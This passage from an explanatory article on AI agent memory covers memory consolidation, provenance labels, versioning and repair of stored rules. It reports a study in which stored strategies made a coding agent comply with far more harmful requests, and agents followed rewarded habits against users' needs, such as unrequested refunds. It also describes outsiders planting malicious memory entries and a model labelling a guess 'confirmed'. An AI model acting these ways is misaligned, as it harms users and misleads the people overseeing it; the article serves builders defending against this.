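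Reports differ on whether dreaming is worth the trouble. Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a post for the company Hatchery, reports that with strong models it adds nothing over letting the agent search its own logs. *memory and dreaming self learning agents talk*, a third party's notes on an Anthropic talk, mentions a sixfold rise in completed tasks on one of the legal company Harvey's benchmarks. Without the starting rate, it's hard to know how large that gain was. Both approaches need the original logs, so it makes sense for a builder to keep those first and add dreaming only if searching them isn't enough.

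### When past success makes an agent less careful

An entry can help with ordinary tasks and still make an agent less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent fix software bugs and save general strategies over three rounds. They then gave it harmful coding requests. The agent refused 99.4% of them without the strategies but only 54.4% with them, and the share that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Because the comparison was with an agent that had no stored text, it doesn't show which part of the strategies made the agent refuse less often.

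They also tested whether agents would follow a habit that had worked before when it no longer served the user. In one example, a customer-service agent learns that refunds bring good feedback and starts offering them to people who haven't asked. In another, a medical agent with a record of successfully calming patients tells someone who has been shot to breathe deeply. In more than 60% of the main test's 40 cases, leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had worked before over what the user or the business needed.

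Shao and colleagues wrote the past experiences for these 40 cases by hand. The result shows that agents can learn the wrong lesson from success, but it doesn't show how often they would collect such experiences in normal work. They saw similar behaviour in a smaller test with simulated conversations, so a shop shouldn't use customer ratings as its only measure of whether an entry worked.

Outsiders can also plant harmful entries in an agent's library. These entries persist after the session ends and can affect later jobs for other people. In the same study, agents failed to recognize and reject malicious tools from outside sources nearly 93% of the time. Builders should therefore limit who and what can add to the library.

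### Recording the source of each rule

*Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), which presents another memory system, criticizes existing ones because they "blur the line between evidence and inference". A simple remedy is to label every rule as observed or guessed and to record where it came from. For the refund report, two invented rules might look like this:

```
RULE    The sales report leaves refunds out.
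STATUS  observed
SOURCE  March run, step 9

RULE    Refunds reach the sales report a month later.
STATUS  guess, not tested
SOURCE  March run, step 10
```

The agent can then test the second rule before relying on it. The label should change only when the agent can cite evidence, since a model can write "confirmed" above a guess, as happened in the game. The notes on Anthropic's talk describe reviews that add the time of each check and the transcript that supported it.

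The source recorded for a new entry should also include any stored entries the agent was using when it wrote it. Otherwise, the owner might delete a bad refund procedure but miss a quarterly report procedure into which the agent copied the same mistake.

Keeping earlier versions makes it possible to undo a bad change. ZenML's *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems* lists version history and permissions among the features of Anthropic's memory system. In the talk, a review produced a list of changes to the existing memory, which a person can inspect more easily than a complete rewrite. But if the first version was wrong, restoring it won't help, and the agent has to return to the trace.

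There is little research on this kind of repair. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) quotes a survey of 435 papers, which found more work on collecting and retrieving memories than on controlling, recovering or giving them up.

Correcting the library also doesn't correct the work an agent has already done with it. If the refund procedure has used the wrong column since April, a repair in September fixes only later reports. The owner needs a log of every run that used the procedure to know which earlier totals to recalculate.
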